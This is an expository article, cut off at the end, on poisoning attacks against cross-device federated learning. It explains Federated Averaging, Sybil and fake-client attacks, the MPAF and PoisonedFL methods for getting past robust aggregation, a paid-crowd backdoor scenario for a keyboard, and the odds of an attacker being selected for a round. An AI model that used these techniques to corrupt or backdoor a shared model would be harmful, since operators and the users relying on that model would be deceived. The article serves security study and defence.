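# Poisoning risk in cross-device federated learning with large, open and anonymous participant pools

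## How cross-device federated learning works and how it can be poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server sends the current model to each participating device or program, called a client. The client improves its copy on its own data and sends back the change, called an update, and the server merges the updates. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016 with mobile phones in mind, and phones remain the standard case. For example, a keyboard app can learn which word people tend to type next without Google collecting what they typed. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), distinguishes two settings. In cross-silo federated learning, the participants are organisations, typically between two and a hundred. In cross-device federated learning,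 they are phones or other small devices, possibly billions, and only a small sample takes part at any one time.

Federated learning is meant to protect privacy, but it requires the server to accept changes to its model from machines it does not own, computed from data it cannot access. In a poisoning attack, someone who controls a few clients exploits this by feeding them bad data or sending bad updates, so that the shared model gets worse or does something the attacker wants.

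### One training round

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner et al., 2019) describes the Android system that Google was then running on about ten million devices a day. Google has since moved keyboard training to a different design, but much of the research on poisoning still assumes a protocol close to the 2019 one.

A phone becomes eligible when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. It then checks in by opening a connection to the server and signalling that it is ready to work on a particular problem, such as next-word prediction. Tens of thousands of phones may check in during the same time window. The server draws a random sample, typically a few hundred, and tells the others when to reconnect. Between 6 and 10 percent of the chosen phones drop out, so the server invites 130 percent of the number it needs, for example 390 phones to get 300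 reports.

Each chosen phone downloads the current model and a plan, a file that specifies which stored examples to use, how to batch them and how many passes to make. The phone trains the model, then reports the difference between the trained model and the one it received. The server adds these differences to a running total as they arrive and closes the round once it has enough. It discards late reports, which accounted for 22 percent of sessions in one population that Google measured. If too few phones report in time, the server abandons the round. Otherwise it updates the model and begins another round. Training Google's next-word model, which has 1.4 million parameters, took 3,000 rounds of two or three minutes each and involved 1.5 million users over five days.

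The server keeps the running total in memory and never writes individual updates to disk. This leaves no log of people's updates for an intruder in the data centre to steal, but it also means that nobody can use such a log after a bad round to find the phone that caused it.

### The average, and what one client can do to it

The method of combining updates is called Federated Averaging. Client *k* starts from the shared parameters *w* and goes through its local data in small batches. For each batch *b* it takes one step:

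w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the model's predictions are, ∇ℓ is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the length of the step. After the last batch the client holds its own version, wₖ. It sends the server a weight nₖ, which is the number of batches it used, and the weighted update

Δₖ = nₖ (wₖ − w)

The server then computes

new w = w + (Σ Δₖ) / (Σ nₖ)

so that clients with more data count for more. Both Δₖ and nₖ come from the client, and nothing in the formula depends on how the client arrived at them.

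Suppose the model has a single parameter and the server averages updates from five clients, each with weight 1. Four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, which add up to 4.0. If the fifth client were also honest and sent 1.0, the parameter would rise by 1.0. A hostile client that wants the parameter to fall by 1.0 instead can send −9, because (4.0 − 9) / 5 = −1.0. More generally, it can produce any average T by sending 5T − 4.0. The attacker does not know the 4.0, but it can estimate it by first training honestly on its own data and assuming that the other clients' updates are roughly similar.

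An attacker has to send a larger update when the round has more clients. In a round of 300 clients where the honest updates average 1.0, the attacker must send −599 to reverse the overall average to −1.0. The server could easily spot an update that large if it were able to inspect individual updates.

A hostile client can also exploit its weight, which is less conspicuous. If it sends an unremarkable change of −1 but claims 96 batches where the others have one each, the average becomes (4.0 − 96) / 100 = −0.92. This does nearly the same damage without an outsized change. A server that trusts clients to report how much data they hold must therefore guard against false batch counts as well as outsized changes.

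### Kinds of poisoning

An attacker can corrupt either the data a client trains on or the update it sends. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies the training examples but leaves the software unmodified. For example, a script types the name of one café thousands of times into the keyboard, and the phone trains on that text. In model poisoning, the attacker chooses the update itself, like the −9 above. For the keyboard, this means a tampered app that reports an invented update instead of one learned from typing. Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because an attacker who controls the output can send any update that bad data could produce, while an attacker using unmodified software is limited to updates that a few short training steps can reach.

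Attacks also differ in their aims. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which degrade the model in general and which much of the literature calls Byzantine, from backdoors. An untargeted attack could make the keyboard suggest "the" after every word. A backdoor could leave it working normally, except that after "my bank is" it would always suggest one particular bank. An attacker can pursue either aim with either method.

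The difference in aim greatly affects how easily an attack is detected. Bonawitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google compared each newly trained model with the existing one in a live experiment before showing users its predictions. A keyboard model that suggests junk fails this comparison at once, but one with a single corrupted phrase may pass because hardly anyone in the experiment types that phrase.

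The software that operators use mostly does not guard against poisoning. Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms and simulators from companies and universities. All 14 offer plain averaging, but they could list an aggregation rule designed to withstand hostile updates for only three.

### Secure aggregation, differential privacy and norm bounding

Operators do use other protections, mostly for the sake of privacy, and three of them bear directly on poisoning.

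Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol in which each phone masks its update, and the server can remove the masks only from the sum. In 2019 the protocol's overhead limited a group to hundreds of phones. By 2024, Google was using a version that handles thousands of devices in a round (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024, *Federated Learning in Practice*). In the toy example, the server would see only the sum, −5.0, and could not tell that one of the five numbers was −9.

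Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the trained model would be nearly the same whether or not any one person's data was included. Developers usually provide this guarantee by limiting the size of each client's contribution and adding random noise to the total. By 2024, Google had trained and launched more than thirty keyboard language models with such guarantees.

Norm bounding uses only the first half of that recipe. It shrinks any update longer than a limit C to length C and leaves shorter ones unchanged. With C = 1.5, the hostile −9 becomes −1.5, and the five clients' average is (4.0 − 1.5) / 5 = 0.5, which is half the honest progress but in the right direction. Because the limit doesn't restrict an update's direction, several hostile clients, or one that participates repeatedly, can still push the model where they like, but more slowly.

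### What Google, Apple and Meta run now

Unlike the 2019 design, Google's current one doesn't have phones compute updates, which changes the poisoning problem. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe this system, which now trains models for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. Each phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them with a policy that names the only programs allowed to process them. Trusted execution environments, hardware-isolated areas of a server whose running code outsiders can verify, then decrypt the examples and do all the training.

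To train a Japanese language model, the old system ran for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and trained on all of them. Training an English model took three weeks instead of two months. So far the models are small, with up to ten million parameters, and it is not clear how many of Google's other federated models have moved to the new system.

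This is arguably no longer federated learning under the 2019 survey's definition, which requires raw data to stay on the device. Google's researchers had already proposed a new definition in 2024, based on the user's control over the data rather than where the computation happens.

The 2026 paper is about privacy, but its design also affects poisoning. A client that uploads examples cannot send an update such as −9, because the program in the trusted environment computes the update itself. This rules out model poisoning in the strict sense. Data poisoning is still possible and may become easier, because someone who has tampered with the phone's software could upload text that nobody typed, and the operator cannot decrypt the uploads to check them for anything odd.

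In Apple's most recent published deployment, devices still train the model locally and send updates for aggregation. Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, trained a model that picks which app should answer a request to the phone's assistant, such as a request to play music. Devices applied differential privacy and encrypted the updates they sent. Apple then tested the trained model on about 15 million devices for two weeks, and the assistant had to ask users which app they meant 15.6 percent less often. It is harder to establish what Apple runs in late 2026. Apple (2026) lists federated learning among the subjects of its 2026 privacy workshop, but this is evidence of research, not deployment.

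Meta's public record is stronger on collecting statistics from devices than on training models with them. It built a federated learning system called Papaya, in which phones compute updates at their own pace and a trusted execution environment combines them. More recently it has focused on federated analytics, where devices answer a statistical query, usually once, and no model goes back and forth. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of such a system on nearly 100 million Android devices. A conference talk by Aketi and Srinivas (2025), *Scaling Federated Systems at Meta*, describes an analytics system designed for billions of devices, a simulator for federated learning, and unspecified "internal use-cases" already deployed. Google also continues to develop secure aggregation for analytics. Gascón and Raykova (2026) combine a new version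 of the protocol with trusted hardware in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*.

For an attacker, poisoning a model is a different problem from falsifying the answer to a single query, which distorts one statistic. A false update enters a model that later rounds build on and that millions of phones may end up running.

### Phone fleets and consortia

Hospitals, banks and laboratories also use federated learning. Results are often carried over between their setting and the cross-device one, but this requires care. *Advances and Open Problems* and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) give typical figures for both settings.

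| | Phone fleet | Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Millions, up to billions | Two to a hundred, sometimes hundreds |
| Taking part in a round | A random sample, typically 50 to 5,000 | Most or all of them |
| What the server knows | No client identifiers | The name of each member |
| Agreement with the operator | An app and an opt-out setting | Contracts and formal approval |
| Repeated contact | Perhaps once per model | Nearly every round |

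The entry on repeated contact for phones is an idealisation. Google's 38-day Japanese run had 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each. Its 8.5 million devices filled those 19.5 million places, so each took part a little more than twice on average. That is still far less contact than the server has with a hospital that reports in every round for months, whose updates it can compare with earlier ones.

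Joining a consortium is slow. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) draws on several such projects, including one that joins three American nuclear-weapons laboratories, and finds that agreements and approvals frequently delay projects in regulated fields. Machines then need certificates and access rights to connect, so a stranger cannot simply join.

But a contract only establishes who is responsible for a poisoned update; it doesn't guarantee that members won't send one, and a member's network may have an intruder in it. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) is a proof of concept by researchers at J.P. Morgan, BNY, Royal Bank of Canada and others. It simulated five banks on synthetic data, assumed that all five behaved honestly and did not test poisoning. That assumption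 matters a lot with so few participants, because one bad bank would make up a fifth of every round, like the hostile client in the toy example, whereas one bad phone among ten million would sit out nearly every round.

### Openness, anonymity and size

The phone fleet differs from the consortium in three ways, and it is easy to attribute the effects of one difference to another.

Openness describes who may join, so it determines what an attacker needs to get in. This may be a signature from a hospital's lawyers, a second-hand phone, or nothing.

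Anonymity concerns what the operator knows about participants. Bonawitz and colleagues wanted phones to take part anonymously, which ruled out checking the user's identity, so they relied on attestation, signed evidence that a device and its app are genuine. Anonymity comes in degrees. An operator may not know who owns a client but still recognise that client when it returns. The operator needs this ability, called linkability, to keep a record of a client's past behaviour or to shut out a known attacker.

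Size is the number of clients in the pool. It determines what fraction of the pool a given number of hostile clients makes up, and how often a random draw will pick one of them.

A participant pool that has one of these properties (large, open or anonymous) need not have the others. A delivery company that trains a model on 200,000 phones issued to its own drivers has a large pool, but it is neither open nor anonymous. An attacker has to take over a driver's phone, and the company can work out whose it was. If thirty strangers train a model together over the internet under pseudonyms, the pool is open and anonymous but small. An attacker only has to sign up, and one that signs up thirty times makes up half the group.

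## Open participation: compromised devices, fake clients and misused genuine devices

An attacker can gain many places in an open pool by signing up repeatedly, taking over devices that honest people already use, or feeding chosen data to devices whose hardware and software are untouched. Bonawitz and colleagues considered all of these possibilities in 2019. They expected attestation, which is meant to keep out fake devices, to give some protection against compromised ones too, but left open the problem of content farms, which could use ordinary, untampered phones to steer a model.

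### What each kind of attacker controls

A compromised client is a real person's phone running an attacker's code. The attacker has to get past the phone's defences and stay hidden from its owner, but gains access to genuine data. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) assumes that malware on such a phone can read the owner's training examples, the training code and each version of the shared model that the phone receives, but nothing held by other clients or the server. The malware can therefore work out what update the phone would honestly send, and then send that update, a slightly altered version or something else entirely.

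The basic federated learning protocol does nothing to stop hostile participants. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) pointed out that existing frameworks did not verify that a client had trained correctly, and they saw no way to rely on the devices' own security to keep hostile participants out of a pool of thousands.

A fake client has no owner and usually no physical phone. An attacker can create one with an emulator, which lets an ordinary computer run a copy of a phone's software. Cao and Gong (2022) note in *MPAF* that modern emulators can run many copies at once and give the attacker full control of each. The drawback for the attacker is that an emulated phone holds no honest data, because nobody uses it in daily life. The attacker learns only the shared model, which the server has to send to every client it selects. Like malware, a fake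 client can send any update.

A misused genuine device is a real phone running its original software, used by someone who feeds it chosen data. The attacker controls only what they type and, like any user, can see which words the keyboard suggests. The operator's own training code computes the phone's updates, so the attacker in the earlier toy example could not make up a −9, or claim 96 batches without typing enough text to fill them. Bonawitz and colleagues recommended that app developers cap the store of examples on each phone and delete old ones automatically, which would also limit how much typed text the attacker could use.

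| | Compromised client | Fake client | Misused genuine device |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | Someone else's phone, without the owner noticing | A computer, and an accepted identity for each client | A phone it owns or hires, and what someone types on it |
| What it can know of honest data | The victim's own data, plus the shared model | The shared model only | The suggestions any user sees |
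| What it can send | Any update | Any update | Only what the unmodified software computes from the chosen data |
| What limits the numbers | How many devices it can break into | The price of an identity | How many phones and people it can pay for |

Real attacks may combine these types of client. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies fake clients that run the standard training code, because it assumes the attacker cannot change that code. Hostile participants with real data alter images and give them to the fake clients they create. These clients have no real users, but they can do no more than a misused phone can. The attacker controlled 120 of the 150 participants in the experiment (20 of the 50 original clients, plus five fakes created by each), so the result does not carry over to a large pool. It does show that what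 a client can send has to be considered separately from who is behind it.

### The price of an identity

In a Sybil attack, one attacker gains influence by posing as many participants, usually through fake clients. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) treats this as a way to amplify poisoning rather than as poisoning itself, since it multiplies the clients that send bad updates. An attacker can do the same thing with 500 real phones, at greater expense. Malware on 500 strangers' phones may have a similar effect on the model, but those phones belong to real participants, and the attacker has to break into each one.

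This difference matters most when the honest population is large. Suppose a pool has n genuine devices and the attacker wants to control a share s of the pool. The attacker must either compromise s × n devices or add s × n / (1 − s) fakes, because fakes enlarge the pool as they join. To control a fifth of a pool that starts with one million genuine devices, the attacker needs 200,000 compromised devices or 250,000 fakes.

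The attacker would need more fake clients than compromised devices. But compromising devices takes 200,000 successful break-ins, all on phones that run the right app, while the number of fake clients depends only on how much money or effort it takes to get each one accepted. If it takes almost none, a large honest population is little protection in itself, because the attacker can keep adding clients until it has the share it wants.

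Easily created identities also undermine an assumption behind many defences, that the operator can put a limit on the number of hostile clients. Trimmed mean, for example, is an aggregation rule that discards the k highest and k lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. It is only dependable if k, which the operator chooses, is at least the number of hostile clients in the round. The operator of a twenty-hospital consortium can argue for a particular k, but in an open pool the attacker decides how many hostile clients there are.

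In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) found two existing defences inadequate against Sybils and designed one that doesn't require assuming how many attackers there are. It gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar. In an experiment in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), this defence failed when the attacker added different noise to each update.

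How easily an attacker can enrol fake clients depends on the operator. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) think that attackers could not get large numbers of fakes into a well-protected system such as Gboard, though they could into weaker ones. Mouri and colleagues likewise expect client verification to catch many fakes. Cao and Gong argue that enrolling fakes is easy because emulators are available, but this shows only that a phone is easy to imitate, not that a server would accept the imitation. All the experiments that follow are simulations in which the fakes have already been admitted.

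### A few victims and many fakes

According to Mozaffari and colleagues, some poisoning papers assume that the attacker has compromised under 1 percent of genuine clients, while others assume that it has added fake clients amounting to more than 10 percent. An attack that looks devastating under one assumption may be irrelevant under the other, so the results are hard to compare.

Mozaffari and colleagues place compromised and fake clients on a single spectrum, with a hybrid attacker in the middle. This attacker compromises a handful of clients, copies their data and trains an image generator on it. The generator's output gives a large number of fake clients realistic data to work from. A compromised phone provides both a place in the pool and a sample of honest data, but the hybrid attacker needs only a few such phones for their data because fake clients provide the places.

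In the main experiment, 1,000 clients trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The server sampled 25 clients in each of 2,000 rounds. The table gives the model's best accuracy, in percent, when the attacker controlled 10 percent of all clients. Besides trimmed mean and norm bounding, the table covers median, which takes the middle value of each parameter, and Multi-Krum, which keeps only updates that lie close to one another.

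| Aggregation rule | No attack | Fakes without data | Fakes and one compromised client | Compromised clients only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76 | 49 | 34 | 33 |
| Trimmed mean | 84 | 44 | 29 | 27 |
| Multi-Krum | 83 | 82 | 48 | 34 |
| Norm bounding (strict limit) | 79 | 53 | 49 | 42 |
| Assumed cost of the attack | | $112 | $111 | $10,000 |

Under median and trimmed mean, one compromised client and 110 fake clients did almost as much damage as 100 compromised clients. Fake clients without data had little effect on Multi-Krum, but it lost 35 points once a single compromised client supplied them with some. This happened even though that client had no pictures from three of the ten classes and only one picture of an aeroplane.

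Mozaffari and colleagues based these costs on assumed prices, not observed ones. They assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the target app, so a usable victim costs $100 and a fake client costs $1. Other prices would change the totals, but the hybrid attack would stay far cheaper as long as usable victims cost much more than fake clients.

The attack depended heavily on the generator. When the attacker had five victims and gave the fake clients copies of their pictures, accuracy under Multi-Krum fell only to 77 percent, against 36 percent with generated pictures. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that copies lead to nearly identical updates, which make it harder for the attacker to find a harmful one that the rule will accept. They also note that an attacker could do without victims if public data resembled the clients' own. That could well apply to a keyboard,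 since public text is plentiful, but they tested only images.

Norm bounding failed for a different reason. Late in training, honest clients have little left to correct, so their updates shrink, while hostile updates stay at the limit. If the limit is 1.5 and honest updates have shrunk to 0.1, one hostile client can move the model as far as fifteen honest ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this imbalance appeared after about round 1,500. A lower limit reduces the imbalance, but the strict limit in the table already lowered accuracy by about five points when there was no attack.

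The results are less general than they look. When Mozaffari and colleagues repeated the test on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters spread over 3,400 clients, no attacker with a 10 percent share lowered the model's accuracy by more than nine points. The comparison between attackers is also uneven, because the fakes without data used a simple attack that was not adapted to the server's defence, while the hybrid and compromised clients used one tuned to the aggregation rule. Some of the gap may come from the better attack rather than the better data. A stronger attack for fakes without data, which would help to settle this, appeared within months.

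### Dragging the model toward a bad one

The simple attack in that comparison was MPAF, which Cao and Gong presented in 2022 as the first model poisoning attack to use fake clients. They were responding to the argument that large deployments are safe because attackers can compromise only a tiny fraction of devices.

An attacker without data cannot tell which update would do the most harm. In MPAF, the attacker instead picks a model known to be bad, such as an untrained one with random parameters. In every round, each fake client sends a greatly enlarged update pointing from the current shared model toward the bad one. The attacker needs only the shared model to work out this direction.

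Cao and Gong simulated an attack in which 100 fake clients joined 1,000 genuine ones, making up 9 percent of the pool. With plain averaging, as few as ten fake clients reduced the model to random guessing. Trimmed mean was more robust, but the server knew exactly how many clients were fake, which no operator of an open pool would know. Even so, the attack cut the model's accuracy by 32 percent on Purchase, a dataset of shoppers' records in 100 classes. Two cruder attacks, which sent random noise or reversed the model's latest change, cut accuracy by at most 4 percent.

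Norm bounding helped only partly. When it was combined with trimmed mean, a clothing-image classifier reached at best 68 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 85 percent without an attack or a norm bound. Tighter bounds narrowed the gap between attacked and unattacked models, but mostly by lowering the unattacked model's accuracy.

### Pushing the same way in every round

The Multi-Krum result suggests that MPAF did little against defences that discard whole updates. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) attributed much of the weakness of earlier attacks to their effects cancelling out over time. They presented their own attack, PoisonedFL, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025.

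They counted how often, from one round to the next, an attack reversed the direction in which it pushed a parameter. Under MPAF, this happened to more than 35 percent of parameters in every round, compared with the 50 percent expected if directions were random. MPAF pushes each parameter from its current value in the shared model toward its value in the bad model, so the push reverses once the parameter passes that target.

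The effect was clearer in another attack, which used honest clients' updates. For about 1,000 rounds, the attack reversed only around 10 percent of its pushes, and the model's error was high. Then reversals became common and the model recovered.

PoisonedFL randomly picks a direction, up or down, for every parameter before the attack starts and never changes it. A random direction works because a trained model depends on its parameters fitting together, and moving them far enough in practically any direction breaks it. Xie and colleagues tried six random choices against three defences and found little difference between the choices.

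Small pushes add up faster when they all go in the same direction. Suppose a defence blocks most of an attack, so that each round moves a parameter by only a = 0.01. After T rounds, the total is a × T if the direction is fixed, but typically only a × √T if it is random each time. Over 6,000 rounds, the fixed direction gives 60 and the random one about 0.8. Honest clients push back, so real totals are smaller, but a defence that looks adequate in any single round can still fail over a whole training run.

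PoisonedFL also adjusts the size of its updates, because a defence may notice and discard one that is too large, while one that is too small achieves nothing. The operator unintentionally shows the attacker how well the defence is working by sending back the shared model in later rounds. If the model is drifting in the chosen direction, the updates are getting through; otherwise, the attack makes them smaller.

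Xie and colleagues tested this on five datasets against eight defences and plain averaging. The attacker had no honest data and did not know which defence the server used. There were 240 fake clients and 1,200 genuine ones, a ratio of 20 percent, so the attacker controlled about 17 percent of the pool. The server sampled a tenth of the pool each round. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the final model got wrong. Random guessing would be wrong on 90 percent of CIFAR-10 and 99 percent of Purchase.

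| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, MPAF | CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, MPAF | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 34 | 90 | 90 | 9 | 99 | 99 |
| Trimmed mean | 35 | 68 | 90 | 8 | 35 | 54 |
| Norm bounding | 35 | 90 | 90 | 8 | 26 | 71 |
| Multi-Krum | 35 | 35 | 90 | 11 | 12 | 74 |
| FLTrust | 35 | 34 | 89 | 21 | 23 | 67 |
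| FLAME | 38 | 37 | 80 | 12 | 12 | 28 |

FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset. FLAME groups clients by the direction of their models and drops the groups that look suspicious. Neither filter caught every hostile update. On the Purchase dataset, 44 percent of them got past FLAME and 32 percent got past Multi-Krum. In 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation rule, PoisonedFL left the model no better than random guessing, or nearly so. With only 60 fake clients, it still broke every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

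These results also bear on the hybrid attacker. Mozaffari and colleagues found that Multi-Krum easily excluded fake clients that had no data, so an attacker seemed to need at least one compromised device. PoisonedFL got past Multi-Krum without one. The earlier fake clients apparently failed more because of a poor strategy than because they had no data.

Xie and colleagues varied the share of clients sampled each round from 1 to 100 percent of the pool and saw almost no change in the damage. Cao and Gong had found the same for MPAF. But the proportion of fake clients in the pool stayed fixed throughout. At a sampling rate of 1 percent, a round had about 14 clients, of which two or three were fake on average. The tests show that small samples do not protect a pool in which a sixth of the clients are fake, but they do not cover an attacker who controls one client in a thousand and would be absent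 from most rounds of that size.

### A retest with different results

Mouri and colleagues later ran PoisonedFL against many of the same defences and found the attack much less effective. On CIFAR-10 it still lowered the model's accuracy by 62 points under plain averaging and 51 under trimmed mean. But it lowered accuracy by only 3 points under Multi-Krum, 6 under FLTrust and 9 under FLAME, while Xie and colleagues had measured losses of 43 to 55 points under those three defences.

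The retest by Mouri and colleagues used 50 clients that took part in every round, and most of its datasets gave all clients similar data. These conditions explain little of the difference in results, because Xie and colleagues had found that PoisonedFL worked under each of them. Mouri and colleagues also simulated a pool of 50,000 clients with 500 in each round, and PoisonedFL again lowered accuracy by less than seven points under FLTrust or FLAME.

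The length of training is a more likely reason. The CIFAR-10 retest lasted 255 rounds and the original lasted 10,000, so an attack that relies on accumulating small pushes had about one fortieth of the time. The attack also needs time to find a push size that the rule will accept. This matters most under rules that discard whole updates, and the results differ most under those rules. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the attack's effect on Google's earlier keyboard training, which lasted about 3,000 rounds, would fall somewhere between the effects in the two experiments.

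Another reason for caution is that each paper introduces its own attack and finds that it beats the others, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's.

Even when PoisonedFL works, it produces an obviously broken model. Xie and colleagues describe the result as denial of service, because the operator would eventually abandon such a model. Google compares a new keyboard model with the old one before release, which would catch the broken model before users saw it. The operator would still lose weeks of training and might not know whom to exclude before trying again. Cao and Gong suggested that an attacker could instead move the shared model toward one with a backdoor, which would be harder to notice, but they left that for future work.

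### A paid crowd with real phones

Suppose a marketing firm wants a phone keyboard to suggest one bank's name to everyone. It pays 10,000 people to type "my bank is" followed by that name, several times a day, on their own phones.

This is data poisoning carried out by misusing genuine devices. Nobody has broken into the phones, so no clients are compromised. Each phone has a genuine user who counts as one participant, so there are no fake clients and this is not a Sybil attack. Attestation would correctly approve every phone.

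It is debatable whether this is an attack. Football supporters who all type the same chant produce the same kind of data, and a good keyboard should learn the chant. The crowd differs only in that someone is paying it for a purpose other users would object to, and neither the payment nor the purpose appears in an update.

A content farm with 10,000 phones on racks would be easier to defend against. One firm would be posing as 10,000 users, which is a Sybil attack using real phones, and a reliable limit of one client per person would stop it. That limit would not stop the crowd of paid participants, because each one is a different person. The crowd's main constraint is money, since each extra participant must be paid, whereas an extra emulator costs almost nothing if the server accepts it.

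The crowd could not wreck the whole model in the way PoisonedFL does, because it makes up only 0.1 percent of a pool of ten million and its phones send ordinary updates that mostly reflect normal typing. But to change what the model predicts after "my bank is", it only needs to outweigh the other users who type that phrase. If one user in 10,000 types it during the training period, that makes 1,000 people, and the crowd outnumbers them ten to one.

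The usual protections work poorly against large groups of people acting together. Norm bounding doesn't affect updates of normal length. Differential privacy's guarantee weakens as the group grows, and it can't be made strong enough to block a group of thousands because a useful keyboard has to learn what thousands of people type.

In Google's current system, phones upload examples instead of updates. This leaves attackers who use malware or emulators in much the same position as those who pay a crowd to type, except that they don't have to pay anyone for the typing. The phones also don't need to receive the model between rounds, so the MPAF and PoisonedFL attacks would lack the information that guides them.

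## Population size: how often an attacker is selected

A hostile client can affect the model only in rounds when the server selects it. In the PoisonedFL simulations, the attacker controlled about a sixth of the pool, so some of its clients took part in nearly every round. In a pool of millions, an attacker may wait dozens of rounds before any of its clients is selected.

The number of clients an attacker controls, its share of the population and its share of a single round are different quantities that are easy to confuse. An attacker with 1,000 clients in a pool of one million has 0.1 percent of the population. In one round of 300 clients it may have none, and in the next it may have two, or 0.67 percent of that round. Only the share of the round affects aggregation rules such as trimmed mean.

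### The chance of getting into a round

Let m be the attacker's share of the population and n the number of clients that the server draws at random. Each place in the round goes to an honest client with probability 1 − m, so all n places do with probability (1 − m)^n. The chance that the round contains at least one attacker is therefore

1 − (1 − m)^n

The formula treats the draws as independent, although the server cannot pick the same client twice in a round. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues note in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) that the exact number of attackers follows a hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for this. The difference matters in a small pool. In an example from *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023), a server draws 20 clients from a pool of 100 that includes five attackers. The exact chance of drawing at least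 one attacker is 68 percent, while the formula gives 64 percent. In a pool of millions, the two results are nearly identical.

The table applies the formula to rounds of 300 clients, as in Google's 2019 system, and of 6,500, as in its later keyboard training.

| Attacker share | Chance per round of 300 | Rounds affected out of 1,000 (300 clients each) | Rounds affected out of 1,000 (6,500 clients each) |
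|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3% | 30 | 478 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 259 | 999 |
| 1% | 95% | 951 | 1,000 |

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) consider the first two shares the realistic maximums for model poisoning and data poisoning, respectively.

Larger rounds include the attacker's clients more often, but they also dilute each hostile update among more honest ones. If the attacker controls 0.01 percent of clients, 1,000 rounds of 300 clients contain about 30 hostile updates among 300,000, and 1,000 rounds of 6,500 contain about 650 among 6.5 million, which is the same proportion. If the server bounds the length of updates, the attacker's influence depends mostly on this proportion, so the size of the round makes little difference. If the server takes a plain average without a bound, one hostile client can offset the dilution by sending a larger update.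 The attacker's influence then depends on how many rounds include a hostile client, so larger rounds help the attacker.

### What a large population protects against

Suppose an attacker can afford 10,000 fake clients and the server draws 300 clients per round.

| Genuine devices in the pool | Share held by the fakes | Rounds affected out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1% | 949 |
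| 10 million | 0.1% | 259 |
| 1 billion | 0.001% | 3 |

In the largest pool, the fakes would fill about nine of the 900,000 places in a 3,000-round training run. Nearly all of the fakes would never take part. Avent and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 10 million devices typically help to train one model, even when the population is in the billions.

This protection depends on the attacker having a fixed number of clients. An attacker whose malware infects one phone in a thousand would control ten phones in a pool of 10,000 and a million in a pool of a billion, and would be selected in about 26 percent of rounds in both cases. A larger pool also doesn't help when fake clients cost almost nothing.

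A modest-sounding share of malicious clients can also mean a very large number of devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that for an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, the 25 percent assumed in some attack papers would mean 250 million phones. Even 0.1 percent would be a million. But these figures are based on total installations, and the pool for any one model is usually far smaller.

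### The pool behind one model

Google trained Gboard's next-word models separately for each combination of language and country. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate that the device populations ranged from 830,000 for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil, though they could not measure the sizes precisely.

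The same 10,000 fake clients would make up 1.2 percent of the Portuguese pool but only 0.06 percent of the Brazilian pool. With 6,500 devices in a round, the attacker would have about 77 clients per round in Portugal and four in Brazil. An attacker would need only about 830 devices to make up 0.1 percent of the Portuguese pool. An attacker with emulators could presumably choose the smaller pool by changing the language and region settings, whereas an attacker who spreads malware is limited by where the victims live.

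Phones in Google's 2019 system had to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network. They also needed a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory, which shrank the pool further. Bonawitz and colleagues observed four times as many participating devices at the busiest time of day as at the quietest, in a population mostly in the United States. People use their phones during the day and charge them at night, but an emulator can appear idle and charging at all hours.

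If honest phones are ready for a fraction h of the time and hostile clients for a fraction f, the attacker's share of the clients that are ready is

m f / (m f + (1 − m) h)

For a small m, this is roughly m × f / h. For example, a population might have 1,000 fakes that are always ready and one million honest phones, of which 20 percent are ready at night and 5 percent by day. The attacker then has 0.1 percent of the population, but 0.5 percent of the ready clients at night and 2 percent by day. Its chance of getting into a round of 300 is 78 percent at night and over 99 percent by day, compared with 26 percent if the fakes were ready only as often as honest phones. The percentages for honest phones are made up, but Google measured the same fourfold swing between night and day.

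### Clients that are always ready

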